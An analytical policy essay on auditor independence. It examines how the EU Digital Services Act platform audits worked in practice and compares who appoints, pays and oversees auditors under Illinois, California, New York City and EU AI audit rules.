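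The independence rules in the EU's Digital Services Act are stricter than those of Illinois. The auditing organisation can't have provided other services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any in the 12 months after. It can't perform these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the outcome. A firm that designed a platform's complaints system in March therefore couldn't audit that system in September. The same firm could apparently still give the company tax advice if this caused no other conflict of interest.

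The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and many of the auditors' overall opinions were negative. An auditor chosen by the company therefore does not always produce a clean report. Large accounting firms publicly reported that technology companies had broken the law, despite having much to gain from keeping those companies as clients.

Part of the explanation is that, under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails on one minor point therefore gets the same overall label as one that fails on twenty, and the labels may make the auditors look tougher than they were. A fairer test is whether the auditors reported the serious breaches, which readers can judge only from the individual conclusions.

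Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This may have been sensible, since an auditor may lack evidence that a public investigator has. But it left readers without an independent opinion on some of the questions they cared about most.

The auditors also had more discretion on some duties than on others. Anyone can check whether a platform has a working complaint form, but judging whether the company has properly assessed its effects on children's mental health is much harder, and the law doesn't give a precise measure of success. The Commission's audit rules let platforms supply the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. An auditor can reject those benchmarks, but starting from the client's definition of success makes a mild conclusion easier to reach. Illinois auditors will have the same problem when they review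 a framework that the developer wrote.

As a safeguard, the Commission can itself demand information, inspect a company's premises, appoint outside experts to help, and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. An auditor who approved a practice that the Commission later punished would look careless. In the client-loss model, the Commission's powers raise the auditor's chance of getting caught, although the platform can still replace an auditor it dislikes.

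The European platform audits provide some evidence that formal rules can work better when a capable public authority might check the same facts. Every large platform came under both the independence rules and the Commission's scrutiny, so the audits can't be used to separate the effects of the two. They also don't show what the auditors would have reported if someone else had appointed them. The EU could find out by choosing a second auditor by lot for a few platforms each year and comparing the two reports.

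### Which rules change who appoints

The table compares the rules for auditors and for evaluators who do similar work. It omits New York's RAISE Act because the act doesn't require an audit, and the White House accord because it isn't binding.

| Rule | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Conflicts barred | Cooling-off period | Who checks the auditor? | What becomes public? | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
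| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Financial interest on either side, pay tied to results | None | No dedicated body | Summary and redacted report | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The company, from a state registry | Usually the company | Any interest likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work | 12 months for some former employees | State agency or accountancy board, mainly after complaints | Details about the auditor, but not the audit | 2029 |
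| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an approved verifier | The company may | Dependence on the company, pay tied to results | None set in the law | State agency, which can end a designation | The state's criteria | Criteria due by 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Left open | Evaluator must be independent | None | No dedicated body | Summaries where necessary | 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | Panel members must be independent of AI providers | None set in the article | The Commission | Nothing required | 2026 |
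| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | The platform | Related services, pay tied to results | 12 months before and after, for related services | No dedicated body | Redacted report | First reports in 2024 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | Work on the software, job or financial interest during the audit | None | No dedicated body | Summary of results | 2023 |

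Only Article 92 takes the choice of a particular examiner away from the company, and only when the Commission decides to use it. Under California's two laws, the state will control who can enter the registry or hold a designation, and it can remove an auditor from either, but a company may choose anyone who qualifies. The Digital Services Act's ten-year limit also restricts the choice a little, although ten years is long enough for an auditor to develop very close ties to a client.

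Illinois, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU code mostly define who counts as independent or competent and leave the appointment to the company. AEF-1's disclosures and the equity rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* do the same. The paper's proposed inspection body could remove bad auditors, which would give it some control over which auditors companies can choose, but it wouldn't assign an auditor to a developer.

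None of these laws assigns auditors by lottery or gives them a fixed term protected against early dismissal. Illinois could add such a term without creating a new institution. It could require each developer to keep its auditor for three years, forbid reappointment, and allow earlier dismissal only with the attorney general's approval, for reasons such as a security breach. The developer would still choose the auditor and could look for a lenient one, but it could no longer punish the auditor for being strict.
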